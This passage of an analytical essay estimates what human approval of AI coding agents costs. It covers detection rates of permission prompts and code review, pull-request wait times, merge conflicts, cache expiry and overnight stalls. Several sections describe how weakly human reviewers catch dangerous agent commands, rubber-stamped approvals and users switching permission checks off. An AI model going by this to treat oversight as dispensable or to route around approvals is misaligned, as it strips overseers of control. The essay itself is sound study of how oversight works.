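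They spent about 7.8 minutes on average on these tasks, or $13 of labor at $100 an hour. If one change in ten contained such a defect, and every change took that long to review, each defect fixed would cost about $330. That is roughly a sixtieth of the cost of stopping a dangerous command, although the review takes nearly 50 times as long as the prompt. Both error rates are assumptions, and a dangerous command may do far more harm than a bug. Still, a company that judged checks by cost per error caught could sensibly drop the ten-second prompt and keep the eight-minute review.

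The result also depends on who does the checking. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Someone who finds 3.4 times as many defects in the same time is cheaper per defect even at three times the wage. (There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the ratio is uncertain.)

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the supplied tests, but in 23 of these they did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In five others, they produced output that revealed the defect but didn't recognize it. Participants usually didn't know when they had failed to fix a defect, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organization that asked its reviewers whether the checks were working would therefore be told that they were.

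### Low detection as saved labor

The main difficulty for this view is that the detection rate depends on how carefully people review. A person who glances at a prompt for two seconds instead of reading it for two minutes saves nearly all the review labor, and the log still records a human approval. If the company later measures how little the check catches and removes it for that reason, the original cause is still the cost of people's time.

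The same kind of search formula that Lijo uses shows what careful reading might cost. If a reader is equally likely to notice the danger in each further second, then

Detection rate = 1 − e^(−t / T)

where t is the reading time and T is the average time needed to notice the danger. If 10 seconds of reading gives 13.6% detection, T is about 68 seconds, and matching the classifier's 89% would take about two and a half minutes per prompt. Each prompt would then cost $4.19 instead of 28 cents, and each dangerous command stopped would cost about $47,000 instead of $20,000, because the first seconds of reading find the most.

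Skimming costs less per error caught, even when careful reading is the better choice. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the average dangerous command does about $170,000 of harm, the best reading time is two and a half minutes. If the average harm is below about $19,000, the best choice is not to read at all. The reviewer may also choose differently from the company, because reading less saves the reviewer's own time and someone else may pay for the damage.

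More time may not help as much as the formula implies. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But people who caught the defect then had to repair it, so some of the extra five minutes came after the discovery.

People can also do the work and still leave the decision to the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners analyze data with a coding agent. At each of several decisions, the agent leaned toward one of two defensible options, chosen by a coin flip. Participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time on the analytical decisions, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Neither option was an error, so the trial doesn't measure how well people catch errors. It does show that a person can formally make every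 decision while adding little independent judgment, and more reading time might not change that.

Many users turned prompts off before Anthropic published any detection rate. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Those users knew from experience that the prompts interrupted them and that the commands were nearly always harmless, but they could not know how many dangerous commands they would have missed. An organization could test whether longer reading helps by planting errors, as Anthropic did, and paying some reviewers to spend more time. If those reviewers caught many more errors, labor would be the underlying problem, but if they still caught about 14%, neither faster answers nor extra staff would make the check worth keeping.

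## How much of approval delay is waiting and how much is reviewing

To get answers sooner without giving up its reviewers, a company has to know which part of the delay to shorten. For changes written by agents, the longest part often seems to be the wait before anyone starts reviewing.

The largest set of figures is in LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report ’26* (2026), which covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams in 42 countries. LinearB sorts the pull requests into those an agent made and submitted itself, those a developer made with AI help, and those a developer made with little or no AI help.

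| Who made the change | Pickup time | Review time | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours | 293 |
| Developer with AI help | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours | 408 |
| Developer without AI help | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours | 157 |

Every figure is a 75th percentile, so three quarters of the changes in the class were at or below it. Most changes by agents therefore waited less than 17.6 hours, perhaps much less. LinearB gives median waits only for all classes together. In the middle-ranked organization, the median wait was at most an hour, but the 75th percentile was at least 5 hours and the average at least 15. Reviewers started on most requests quickly, but a minority waited so long that they raised the average far above the median.

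Overnight hours may account for much of the gap between agents and people. If LinearB counts them, a request submitted at 4:00 p.m. and opened at 9:36 the next morning has waited 17.6 hours, only two or three of them working hours.

In the table in LinearB's *AI in software development* (2026), agents' changes took about 52% longer to review after pickup than unassisted ones (6.4 hours compared with 4.2). Only the changes that developers made with AI help were faster, by 23%. These figures don't support the popular account that reviewers get through AI-generated changes twice as fast once they open them. LinearB may have contributed to the confusion by writing, in the summary on the same page, that agents' changes move through review faster after pickup.

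LinearB's review time is also not the time a person spends reading. It runs from the first comment to the merge, so it includes waiting for revisions, further rounds of review and the final merge. Suppose a change waits 17.6 hours, spends 6.4 hours in review and takes someone half an hour to read. Reading then makes up about 2% of the 24 hours. (Adding the two figures is only a rough guide, because the changes that wait longest for pickup needn't be the ones that spend longest in review.)

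LinearB has a reason to emphasize long waits because it sells tools to reduce them. It uses the report to advertise automated code review and automatic routing of pull requests, which it says will "eliminate manual review work and delivery bottlenecks". That doesn't make the timestamps wrong, and LinearB warns that its correlations don't establish causes.

LinearB suggests that agents' changes wait so long for pickup because they often have no clear owner who will push for a review, because companies often give agents low-priority work, and because reviewers hesitate over large changes they don't understand. Most of these explanations don't involve a shortage of reviewers. If reviewers took requests in order of arrival, agents' and people's changes would wait equally long within the same team, however busy the reviewers were. The fivefold gap suggests that reviewers leave agents' changes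 until later, or that agents work mostly in teams with longer queues. LinearB's pooled figures can't separate these possibilities. If low priority is the main reason, the long waits may also do little harm.

### Faster merges in public projects

On public GitHub projects, agents' changes merge sooner than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2.5 million pull requests from 2,860 projects that had received changes from both agents and people. In May 2025 the median time to merge, the paper's measure of delay, was about 20 minutes for agents' changes and 5 hours for people's. By early 2026 it was 2 to 3 hours for agents' changes and about 8 hours for people's. Agents' changes merged faster in every month, but the difference in median time shrank from more than tenfold to roughly threefold.

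A more closely balanced comparison found a much smaller difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) sampled 2,275 merged changes by agents and 2,275 by people from popular Python projects, with equal numbers from each project and period. It measured delay as the number of days a change stayed open before merging. It reported the difference as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen change by an agent took longer than a randomly chosen change by a person, minus the chance that it took less time. The result was −0.146, which the paper classes as negligible. Leaving ties aside, the agent's change merged sooner in about 57% of pairs.

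LinearB's figures don't necessarily conflict with these, because pickup is only one part of the time to merge, and a 75th percentile describes slower cases than a median does. If half of agents' changes merged within minutes and a quarter waited a day for review to begin, agents would look fast at the median and slow at the 75th percentile, even in the same projects.

### Why agents' changes might merge sooner

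Some changes merge quickly because nobody reviews them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation. These figures overstate the lack of oversight, because Duma and colleagues counted a request as unreviewed if nobody commented, even if a maintainer had read and silently approved it.

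Missing reviews could explain most of the 2025 gap in merge time between agents' and people's changes, but not the gap that remains. Agarwal and colleagues found that when agents' changes had a median merge time of 20 minutes, more than half of those that merged had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's changes, yet agents' changes still merged about three times as fast. Duma and colleagues also found similar rates of human participation within projects that had both kinds of author, at 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. The low overall rate of human participation in agents' pull requests therefore seems to come largely from the projects that agents work in.

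A stricter test would be whether a change merged too quickly for anyone to have read the code. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), which compares agents and people in 404 projects, separates out changes that merged within two minutes without review or comment.

Selection is another possible reason, because a study of merge times leaves out changes that never merged. In LinearB's data, 84.4% of people's changes merged within 30 days, but only 32.7% of agents' did. Suppose agents and people each submit ten changes, and in each group reviewers would need 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 hours to finish. If only the four fastest of the agents' changes merge, along with the eight fastest of the people's, the median times are 2.5 hours for agents and 4.5 hours for people. Agents' changes then appear almost twice as fast, even though the two full groups would take the same time to review.

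However, selection doesn't explain the results for individual agents well. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated that 43% of changes by the coding agent Devin merged, the lowest share of the five agents they studied. If selection were the main cause, Devin should have had the largest lead over people in merge time, but its lead was negligible. OpenAI's Codex had the largest lead, and about 74% of its changes merged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the type of work matters too, since developers often give agents documentation, tests and other well-defined tasks that need little discussion.

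Some studies try to avoid the selection problem by timing rejections as well as merges. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) measures from the creation of a request until someone merges or closes it. This still leaves out requests that nobody has decided on, and a recent request has had less time to get a decision. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, the median human request had 36 days to get one and the median agent request had 50, so the slowest human requests are more likely to be missing than the slowest agent requests.

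Whether the reviewer also started the agent may matter more than any of this. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on public projects, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the author was the only human participant in 21.5% of people's. A single other person reviewed 4.6% of the agents' changes and 18.7% of the human ones. The developer who started the agent knows what the change is for and may be at the keyboard when it arrives, so the request doesn't have to wait for a colleague to become free.

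*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) gives an example of how much the right to merge can matter. It examines performance fixes, changes meant to make a program run faster or use fewer resources. In the project Airbyte, human authors merged 136 of their 145 fixes that no one else had approved, while only 8 of the agents' 97 such fixes were merged. Across five projects, 41% of agents' fixes and 80% of people's were merged, but among fixes that another person had approved, the rates were 95% and 96%. Nearly all of these agents' fixes came from Devin. Agents whose human operators could merge the work themselves did about as well as a project's own maintainers.

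This may be the best explanation for the difference between LinearB's figures and the public ones, although none of these studies tests it directly. A company that requires approval from a second person puts every change an agent makes into a colleague's queue. If nobody feels responsible for the change, it can stay there a long time. A public project that lets the agent's operator approve and merge has no such queue, but it loses the second person's independent judgment.

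### One operator and four drones

Pull-request records show when someone first responded, but not what the reviewer was doing until then. In the drone simulation in Cummings and Mitchell (2008), *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, the software recorded both when a drone needed help and what the operator was doing. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defenses, in two 30-minute sessions. They had to reroute drones when threats or targets changed, and in some versions they also had to arm and fire the weapons.

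| Type of wait | What the operator was doing | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Working out a solution for this drone and sending it | 81.5 seconds |
| Queue | Helping another drone before moving straight to this one | 35.0 seconds |
| Loss of situation awareness | Nothing, because they hadn't noticed the problem | 263.7 seconds |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Loss of situation awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

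Cummings and Mitchell then calculated how many drones one person could control:

Drones per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + other waits) + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can work acceptably without attention. Suppose it is five minutes and every problem involves all three waits at their average length. If only interaction time is counted, one person could handle about 4.7 drones. Adding time in the queue lowers this to 3.6, and also adding the time before the operator notices a problem lowers it to 1.8.

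In the harder session of the experiment, the waits cut predicted capacity by different amounts depending on the display. They cut it least, by 36%, with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell call this management by exception, but the operators still had to reroute drones, and they failed to notice some that needed a new route.

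More help from the software did not always shorten the waits. One display highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of drones that needed help immediately. Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the numbers to other work.

The distinction between busy and unaware operators carries over to software agents. A developer may have plenty of time to answer a permission prompt but not notice it because it is in a window they aren't looking at. If the prompt takes 10 seconds to answer and the developer overlooks it for 264 seconds, nearly all of the delay comes from not noticing. The same lapse would add less than 15% to the time taken by a half-hour code review. Pull requests on a shared list can also be delayed because everyone has seen them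 but assumes someone else will review them.

The capacity figures apply much less well to agents. Cummings and Mitchell's drones had to get help before they missed a target or flew into danger. An agent that has asked for approval stops and sends a notification, and its finished code can often wait for a day without harm. Agents that ask for help should therefore go unnoticed less often than the drones did, unless people receive so many notifications that they ignore them. An agent that is making a mistake and hasn't asked for help is more like the drones, because the damage may grow until the supervisor notices.

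### Shorter waits or shorter reviews

The split between waiting and reading determines which remedies can work. In LinearB's rough 24-hour total, starting the review after 3.4 hours instead of 17.6 would shorten the delay by 59%, while cutting the reading time from half an hour to 15 minutes would shorten it by only 1%.

If the reviewer is waiting for the agent, reviewing accounts for most of the delay. In GDPval, experts needed an average of 109 minutes to review a model's work. If an expert starts five minutes after the model finishes, the approval delay is 114 minutes. Starting immediately would shorten it by 4%, and halving the review time would shorten it by 48%. Hiring a second expert wouldn't help with that task unless the two could divide the review. The company would have to make the work quicker to check, check only part of it, or review fewer tasks.

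Reviewing queued requests in a different order can shorten the average wait without adding labor. Suppose three requests are waiting, and they take 60, 10 and 10 minutes to review. If the reviewer starts with the longest, the waits are 0, 60 and 70 minutes, an average of 43. If the reviewer starts with the two short ones, the waits are 0, 10 and 20 minutes, an average of 10. The reviewer works for 80 minutes either way. But the second order delays the long review by 20 minutes, which would be a mistake if that request were the urgent one.

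Extra reviewers can also shorten the queue, especially when current reviewers are almost fully busy, but the company should first check that a shortage is causing the delay. If the same reviewers open people's changes within a few hours but leave agents' changes overnight, they have some spare capacity and are using it on other things. New reviewers might avoid the agents' changes for the same reasons.

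When pickup times are long, LinearB recommends changing the rules for routing and ownership instead of asking reviewers to hurry. LinearB sells routing software, but a company can test the advice without buying anything by making whoever started the agent responsible for getting the change reviewed. If that person is also allowed to approve the change, the wait will probably shrink further, but the review will be less independent.

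### Fast reviews after long waits

AI-assisted changes were the largest in LinearB's data and had the shortest review times. Dividing the 75th-percentile review time by the 75th-percentile size gives about half a minute per line, compared with 1.6 minutes for unassisted changes. The calculation is crude because the largest changes may not be the slowest to review, but the difference is big enough to suggest that people reviewed the AI-assisted changes differently.

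Reviewers may have become more efficient. An automated reviewer may have dealt with routine problems, so that people could concentrate on the design. Reviewing in batches, as Osmani recommends, also produces long waits and short reviews without loss of care. LinearB's review time includes revisions, so it would fall if developers used AI to answer comments faster, even if reviewers read at the same speed as before.

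The reviewers may also have been skimming. In LinearB's survey of engineering leaders, one respondent complained that more code was reaching production "without proper review (rubber stamping)". Agarwal and colleagues analyzed thousands of articles and online discussions in which developers describe similar problems. From these they propose, as hypotheses to test, that reviewers read less deeply when their load is heavier and are less careful when code looks polished. They also cite research in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less over time. An overloaded reviewer's lack of time could cause both the long wait and the hasty review.

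A long review and a short one can leave identical timestamps. Suppose two requests arrive at 10 a.m. One reviewer opens the first at 3 p.m., reads for an hour and approves it at 4 without commenting. Another opens the second at 3:59 and approves it a minute later. A tool that counts pickup time until the first recorded activity would show six hours of pickup and no review time for both requests, because the approval is the first activity it records.

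Later defects offer some evidence about whether quick merges let more mistakes through. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' merged changes caused bugs about as often as people's, or less often. This is mildly reassuring, since the agents' changes had also merged slightly sooner. But documentation and other simple tasks are less likely to cause bugs, so weaker review could go unnoticed. To find out whether its reviewers are skimming, a company would have to record their reading time and compare later defects in changes of similar size and type.

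## Which costs of a late approval remain when agents keep working

Running agents in parallel avoids much of the idle time, because an agent whose task is waiting for approval can start another. The waiting task still finishes later, and the delay also leads to extra computing or more work for the reviewers later on.

### Approvals in sequence

Suppose a project has ten steps, and each needs an approval that takes 16 hours. If every step depends on the approved result of the previous one, the approvals take 160 hours, however many agents the company runs. If the steps are independent and the agents submit them together, the waits overlap and all ten end after 16 hours.

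Real waits vary, and a project with overlapping approvals waits for the slowest one. If the waits still average 16 hours but follow an exponential distribution, the slowest of ten takes about 47 hours on average. Overlapping the approvals then removes about 70% of the 160 hours instead of 90%.

Most projects fall between these extremes, and their longest chain of dependent steps determines the total. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who run several coding agents at once, gives an example with five tasks. Two of them edit the same file, and another two are a new feature and its tests. Three agents can finish in two rounds. A fourth wouldn't reduce the number of rounds, because each pair still has to run in order.

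Agents seem to have little else to do within a task while they wait for approval. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analyzed two weeks of activity on a large commercial agent platform, covering 11.7 million requests to AI models. Tasks whose requests formed a single chain accounted for 77.6% of all requests. In tasks that branched, only 0.2% of pairs of branches ran at the same time. A request to a model is a much smaller step than an approval, but the figures suggest that an agent waiting for a person will usually need a different task to work on.

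### Conflicts with newer changes

A coding agent writes its change against a copy of the shared code. While the change waits for approval, other people and agents merge theirs. If one of those touches the same lines, the version-control system can't combine the two, and someone has to rework the change that is still waiting. If conflicting changes arrive at random, then

Chance of a conflict = 1 − e^(−rate × wait)

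If conflicting changes occur once every five days on average, the chance of a conflict is about 3% after 4 hours and 33% after two days.

Parallel agents raise the rate of conflicts because they merge more changes. If a team merges four times as many changes and each is as likely to conflict as before, the chance of a conflict rises to 12% after 4 hours of waiting and 80% after two days. With more agents, an hour of waiting therefore causes less idle time but more conflicts.

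In public projects, agents' changes often wait at the same time. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 79.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same project. They then tried to merge 716 such pairs. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the pairs written by the same agent product and 41.7% of those written by two different products. If a change waits while three others merge, and each has an independent 19.8% chance of conflicting with it, the chance of at least one conflict is 48%. The merge test detects only overlapping text, so it would miss a change that calls a function in a way that another change has just made invalid.

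The higher figure for mixed products comes from only 115 pairs. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found no similar difference when it compared whole projects. About 31% of agents' changes conflicted with the project's main code, whether the project used one agent product or several.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, found a similar overall rate in a much larger sample. They simulated merges for 107,026 pull requests by agents, and 27.67% conflicted with the code they were meant to join. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines. The sample contains only pull requests that were still open or closed without merging, so it probably overstates the rate for changes that reviewers accept. Conflicts are also common without agents. They cite a study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual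 work.

None of these figures shows how many conflicts the waiting caused. Two agents that start editing the same file at the same moment will probably conflict even if a reviewer approves each change within a minute. Estimating the rate in the formula would require comparing similar changes that waited for different lengths of time. Ogenrwot and Businge's dataset includes timestamps, so that comparison should be possible.

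Most public changes probably don't stay open long enough to go out of date. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 57.7% of the agents' merged changes were merged within six minutes, and those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. If a conflicting change arrives every five days on average, the chance of a conflict within 2.2 hours is less than 2%. Most of the harm from waiting probably falls on the minority of changes that sit for days, and on slow projects. For waits of several hours, a project one standard deviation slower than average took about 2.8 times as long to settle a typical agent's change.

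An agent can often repair a conflict by itself, but the reviewer approved, or was about to approve, something else. If every conflict requires a full new review and another wait of the same length, the average number of reviews per change is

Reviews per change = 1 / (1 − chance of a conflict)

In the five-day example, reading time per change rises from 30 minutes to 31 if approvals take 4 hours, and to 45 if they take two days. At 45 minutes per change, a reviewer who could clear 12 changes a day clears only 8. The queue grows, waits get longer, and more changes conflict.

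Many repairs need only a quick look, so this is close to a worst case. Other repairs take more work. Of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues examined, 27% arose because one change edited a file that the other deleted, and 15% because both created the same file with different contents. In these cases, someone has to decide which version the project needs. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

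Conflicts can also limit parallel work when no person is involved. *Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* describes a managing agent that divides a project among several others and merges their work after automatic tests. Results improved when the number of working agents rose from two to four. They got worse at eight because combining the pieces took more effort than the extra agents saved, a problem that faster human approval would not have solved.

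### Building on a step before its approval

An agent can avoid waiting in a chain by treating an unapproved step as provisional and building the next one on top of it. If the reviewer later rejects the step, the work that depends on it is lost:

Expected waste = chance of rejection × dependent work done meanwhile

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. At that rate, an agent that started on each plan immediately and worked for four hours before the user answered would waste about 1.6 hours of its own work per plan on average.

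In a longer chain the waste adds up, because rejecting an early step also discards everything after it. Suppose an agent builds all n steps before anyone reviews them. The reviewer reads them in order and stops at the first bad one, and the agent redoes that step and everything after it. If each step has a chance r of being rejected every time it is submitted, then

Rounds of review = 1 + n × r / (1 − r)

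Discarded later steps = n × (n − 1) / 2 × r / (1 − r)

The table applies this to ten steps, with 16 hours for each round of review, and ignores the time the agent spends working. The 39% is again the rate for Claude Code's plans, and the 3% is the rate for its permission prompts. The 15% is about the share of agents' pull requests that had not merged, out of the 932,791 that Ogenrwot and Businge started with.

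| Chance of rejection | Waiting for each approval | Building ahead | Later steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 165 hours | 21 hours | 1.4 |
| 15% | 188 hours | 44 hours | 7.9 |
| 39% | 262 hours | 118 hours | 28.8 |

At a rate of 15%, the agent does nearly twice as much work to finish six days sooner. If a step costs $2 in computing, the discarded steps cost about $16, which is worth paying to save 144 hours on almost any project. Even at 39%, the extra computing costs less than an hour of a reviewer's time. The rate could be higher than that, because in LinearB's data from companies, two thirds of agents' changes had not merged after 30 days, though some of those may still have been waiting.

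Building ahead doesn't add review labor as long as the reviewer reads the steps in order, because they never read a step built on one that has already failed. If the steps go to different people as separate pull requests, some reviewers will approve work that becomes useless when a colleague rejects an earlier step. At 15%, they could lose up to four hours on half-hour reviews of the discarded steps.

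An agent can keep working while it waits for approval only if it can undo the steps it takes. It can easily discard code on a separate branch, but it can't provisionally send an email, pay an invoice or delete a customer's data. If the next step is one of these, the agent has to stop until a reviewer approves it.

### What people forget while they wait

A developer who gets an agent's question after two days may have to work out what they originally asked for. According to earlier research summarized in *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017), the longer someone has been away from a task, the more time they need to reconstruct it.

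The time people need to resume work after an interruption depends heavily on the task. In *Multitasking with Alexa* (2019), a voice assistant interrupted people who were copying or rewording text, and they took an average of 3.6 to 5.6 seconds to resume. Programmers take much longer. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber studied recordings of about 10,000 programming sessions by 85 people, counting a new session after every break of 15 minutes or more. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

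Not all of that time went into remembering. Some programmers were probably tracking down a bug or starting something new. But when programmers returned to the block of code they had last edited, they made their first edit within a minute in 35% of cases, which suggests that familiar code helps. Parnin and Rugaber also cite a study of industrial software companies in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption, or $22.50 of labor at $90 an hour.

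Approving a simple command is probably closer to the copying task, and judging a large code change closer to programming. A late review can also require effort from two people, because the reviewer has to learn what the change does and, if they ask for improvements, the developer who started the agent has to recall the task before giving it new instructions. One developer told Long and colleagues that after concentrating on one window, they couldn't remember or even find what they had told Copilot in another.

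Good records reduce this cost. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) found that programmers who saw an automatic summary of their earlier activity completed interrupted tasks about twice as often as those who had only their own notes. Long and colleagues built a tool for supervising parallel agents that plans the tasks, keeps a log of each session and shows which agents need attention. The 16 developers who tried it finished tasks at a 63% higher rate in short exercises and reported less context switching. Since the tool did several things, the result doesn't show how much the logs contributed. The developers also didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents.

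A moderate delay can save labor because it allows the batching that Osmani recommends. Danjou, in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, describes working this way while running a company with five to twenty agents. Staying ready to answer at once also takes attention. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that a person who turns to other work while an agent runs has to keep track of both, because the agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment. An hour's wait is therefore probably worthwhile if it lets the reviewer finish something else. A two-day wait doesn't help the reviewer any more than that, and the developer forgets more in the meantime.

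### What it costs to restart the agent

Agents have to reload their context after a long wait as well. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an agent's instructions and history often run to tens of thousands of tokens. Model providers store the processed history in a cache so the model doesn't have to reprocess it all at each step. When an agent waits too long, the provider clears the cache, and the operator pays to have the whole history processed again at the next step.

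Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the default cache lifetime as five minutes. With Claude Fable 5.2, reading a history of 100,000 tokens from the cache costs 2 cents, and processing and storing it again after it expires costs $1. With the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, reading it also costs 2 cents, and processing and storing it again costs 50 cents.

Khailo (2026), in *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays*, tested how long providers' caches last. Anthropic's were intact after five minutes and gone after six. About half of OpenAI's survived for 15 to 20 minutes, and none lasted half an hour. But reprocessing hardly slows the agent down. After a 30-minute pause, the first word of the reply arrived in 2.9 seconds instead of 1.5 with Anthropic's model, and in 4.4 seconds instead of 1.3 with OpenAI's.

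An agent's software can keep the cache alive during a wait by resending the history at regular intervals. Khailo calculates how long a pause can be before this costs more than starting again:

Longest worthwhile pause = interval × (cost of reprocessing / cost of reading − 1)

Refreshing the cache every four minutes cost less than reprocessing the context for waits of up to about 46 minutes at the Anthropic prices Khailo used in July 2026. Cache reads have since become much cheaper relative to reprocessing, and at current Fable 5.2 prices the limit is about 3 hours and 16 minutes. For a 15-hour wait, keeping the cache alive would cost about $4.50, so it is better to let it expire and pay $1 for reprocessing.

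A dollar pays for about 40 seconds of a reviewer's time at $90 an hour. The charge is trivial for a pull request that waits once, but it matters more for an agent that stops at dozens of permission prompts and waits more than five minutes at each.

That seems to be unusual, at least when people use the agent interactively. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, agents that asked the user a question waited a median of 47 seconds, and about 7% waited more than five minutes. But after 23% of the questions, the model had to process more than half of its input again, so some agents must have lost their cached history for reasons other than a long wait.

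Stored histories also take up scarce, fast memory on the machines that run the models. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) examined three sets of recorded sessions. With 100 sessions open at once, paused sessions held between 27% and 96% of the session-specific cached data, and 73% in the set of long coding sessions. Some were waiting for a person and others for a program to finish. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) separates these two kinds of pause in one set of sessions. Pauses between conversation turns, when the session was waiting for a person, made up only 7% of all pauses but 92.6% of the idle time, and one session resumed after 7.9 days. A provider can clear idle sessions early to keep them from filling its memory, but it then has to reprocess the histories of any that resume.

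Giving the waiting agent another task can make it perform worse. *Switch-SWE* (2026) compared seven coding agents on the same tasks with and without switching between unfinished work. When the agents switched, they solved 6 to 15 percentage points fewer tasks and cost more to run. They mixed up the requirements of different tasks and lost track of their progress. A company would probably do better to leave the waiting agent idle and start a new one on the next task.

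### Work that loses value by the hour

Suppose an outage costs an online shop $6,000 an hour and an agent has a correct repair ready. If the approval takes 30 minutes, the shop loses $3,000 during the wait, even if ten other agents are busy with routine changes.

With a security fix, the cost of waiting is a risk. If attackers would take an average of 30 days to find a flaw, and a break-in would cost $500,000, the conflict formula gives the expected loss. It is about $2,800 for a wait of 4 hours and $32,000 for two days. Once someone has published the flaw, attackers may need only hours, and the same two-day wait could cost nearly the full amount. (All the figures for the outage and the fix are invented.)

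Other work keeps its full value until a deadline and then loses all of it. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) lists 19 documented time limits for a user or an agent to act. Some, such as the time allowed for a double-click, are under a second. Pop-up messages last a few seconds, and one-time login codes and approval requests sent to a phone last ten seconds or more. An agent that reacts in under a second can easily meet the longer limits by itself. But a login code is usually valid for about 30 seconds, and users on Zheng and colleagues' platform took a median of 47 seconds to answer an agent's question. If an agent had to ask before entering a code, the code would often expire before the user answered.

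Reviewers can protect time-sensitive work by taking urgent requests first, as Begeman recommends. This requires a reviewer to be on duty and able to tell which requests are urgent before opening them.

### Questions asked after hours

An agent that asks a question at six in the evening may not get an answer until nine the next morning. It loses up to 15 hours waiting for an answer that takes a person ten seconds to give.

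How much of the night an agent can use depends on how long it works before it needs someone. If it needs a person after T hours of work on average, at random times, then

Expected work before it stops = T × (1 − e^(−length of the night / T))

An agent that stops for permission every ten minutes works for about ten minutes of the 15 hours. One that needs someone every five hours works for about 4.8 hours, and one that needs help every 50 hours works for about 13 hours.

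A list of independent tasks prevents most of the loss. The agent that stops every five hours, or a fresh one that replaces it, would reach about three questions overnight, so the developer would need to leave about four tasks ready. In the morning, three of those tasks would be waiting for a short answer, and each would still be hours behind.

Overnight stops were rare on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, where only 1% of questions waited more than about 25 minutes. That figure excludes questions that nobody ever answered, because a wait is counted only if the agent starts again. A few long stops can add up to more waiting than all the short ones. If one question in 200 waited 15 hours, those questions would add 4.5 minutes to the average wait, nearly six times the median wait.

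Idle nights also waste some of the money spent on the machines. On that platform, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, mainly because people were starting less work, but the chips still used 80% as much power as during the day.

Agents lose time to unanswered questions during the day as well. Developers told Long and colleagues that they periodically discovered an agent had been waiting for an answer, and one called this "wasting my agent's time".

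### How delay becomes labor

The table shows where the cost of each problem ends up.

| What happens during or after the wait | Calendar time | Computing | Human labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next step needs the approved result | One more wait per step | None | None |
| A newer change conflicts | A second wait | Agent repairs the change | Some or all of a second review |
| The reviewer rejects a step that others build on | Another round | Discarded steps | None if read in order, otherwise wasted reviews |
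| People forget the task | Minutes | None | Seconds to half an hour per return |
| The agent's cached history expires | Seconds | Up to $1 per 100,000 tokens with Fable 5.2 | None |
| The work was urgent | Lost sales, exposure or a missed deadline | None | Possibly cleaning up |
| The agent stops overnight | Up to 15 hours | Reprocessing the history | Seconds to answer, plus recalling the task |

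The computing nearly always costs little, and a company short of reviewers should usually be willing to pay for it. Conflicts and forgotten context are more troublesome because they use up reviewers' time.

Suppose a change needs 30 minutes of reading and 10 minutes of switching, in the project where a conflicting change lands every five days. If each conflict requires a full second review, the change takes an average of 41 minutes of labor with a 4-hour wait for approval and 60 minutes with a two-day wait. The longer wait adds about 18 minutes of labor, which costs $27.50 at $90 an hour, or about 63 cents for each of the 44 additional hours of delay.

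So the delay cost rate in this example isn't zero even when no customer is waiting and every agent is busy, but it is low enough that a company could sensibly let such changes wait for several hours. In a project that merges four times as many changes, the labor rises from 46 minutes to more than three hours, and each hour of delay costs $5.20. The change would also go through about five reviews before it merged, so the team would have to change how it works.

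These extra reviews fall on the same people whose shortage caused the wait. A company that measures delay and labor separately would treat slow approvals and overworked reviewers as separate problems, and might try to save labor by letting more requests pile up. Past a certain queue length, that would increase the labor. In the five-day example, if approvals took 4 hours instead of two days, one reviewer working at the same reading speed could clear between 11 and 12 changes a day instead of 8.

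### When waiting is nearly free

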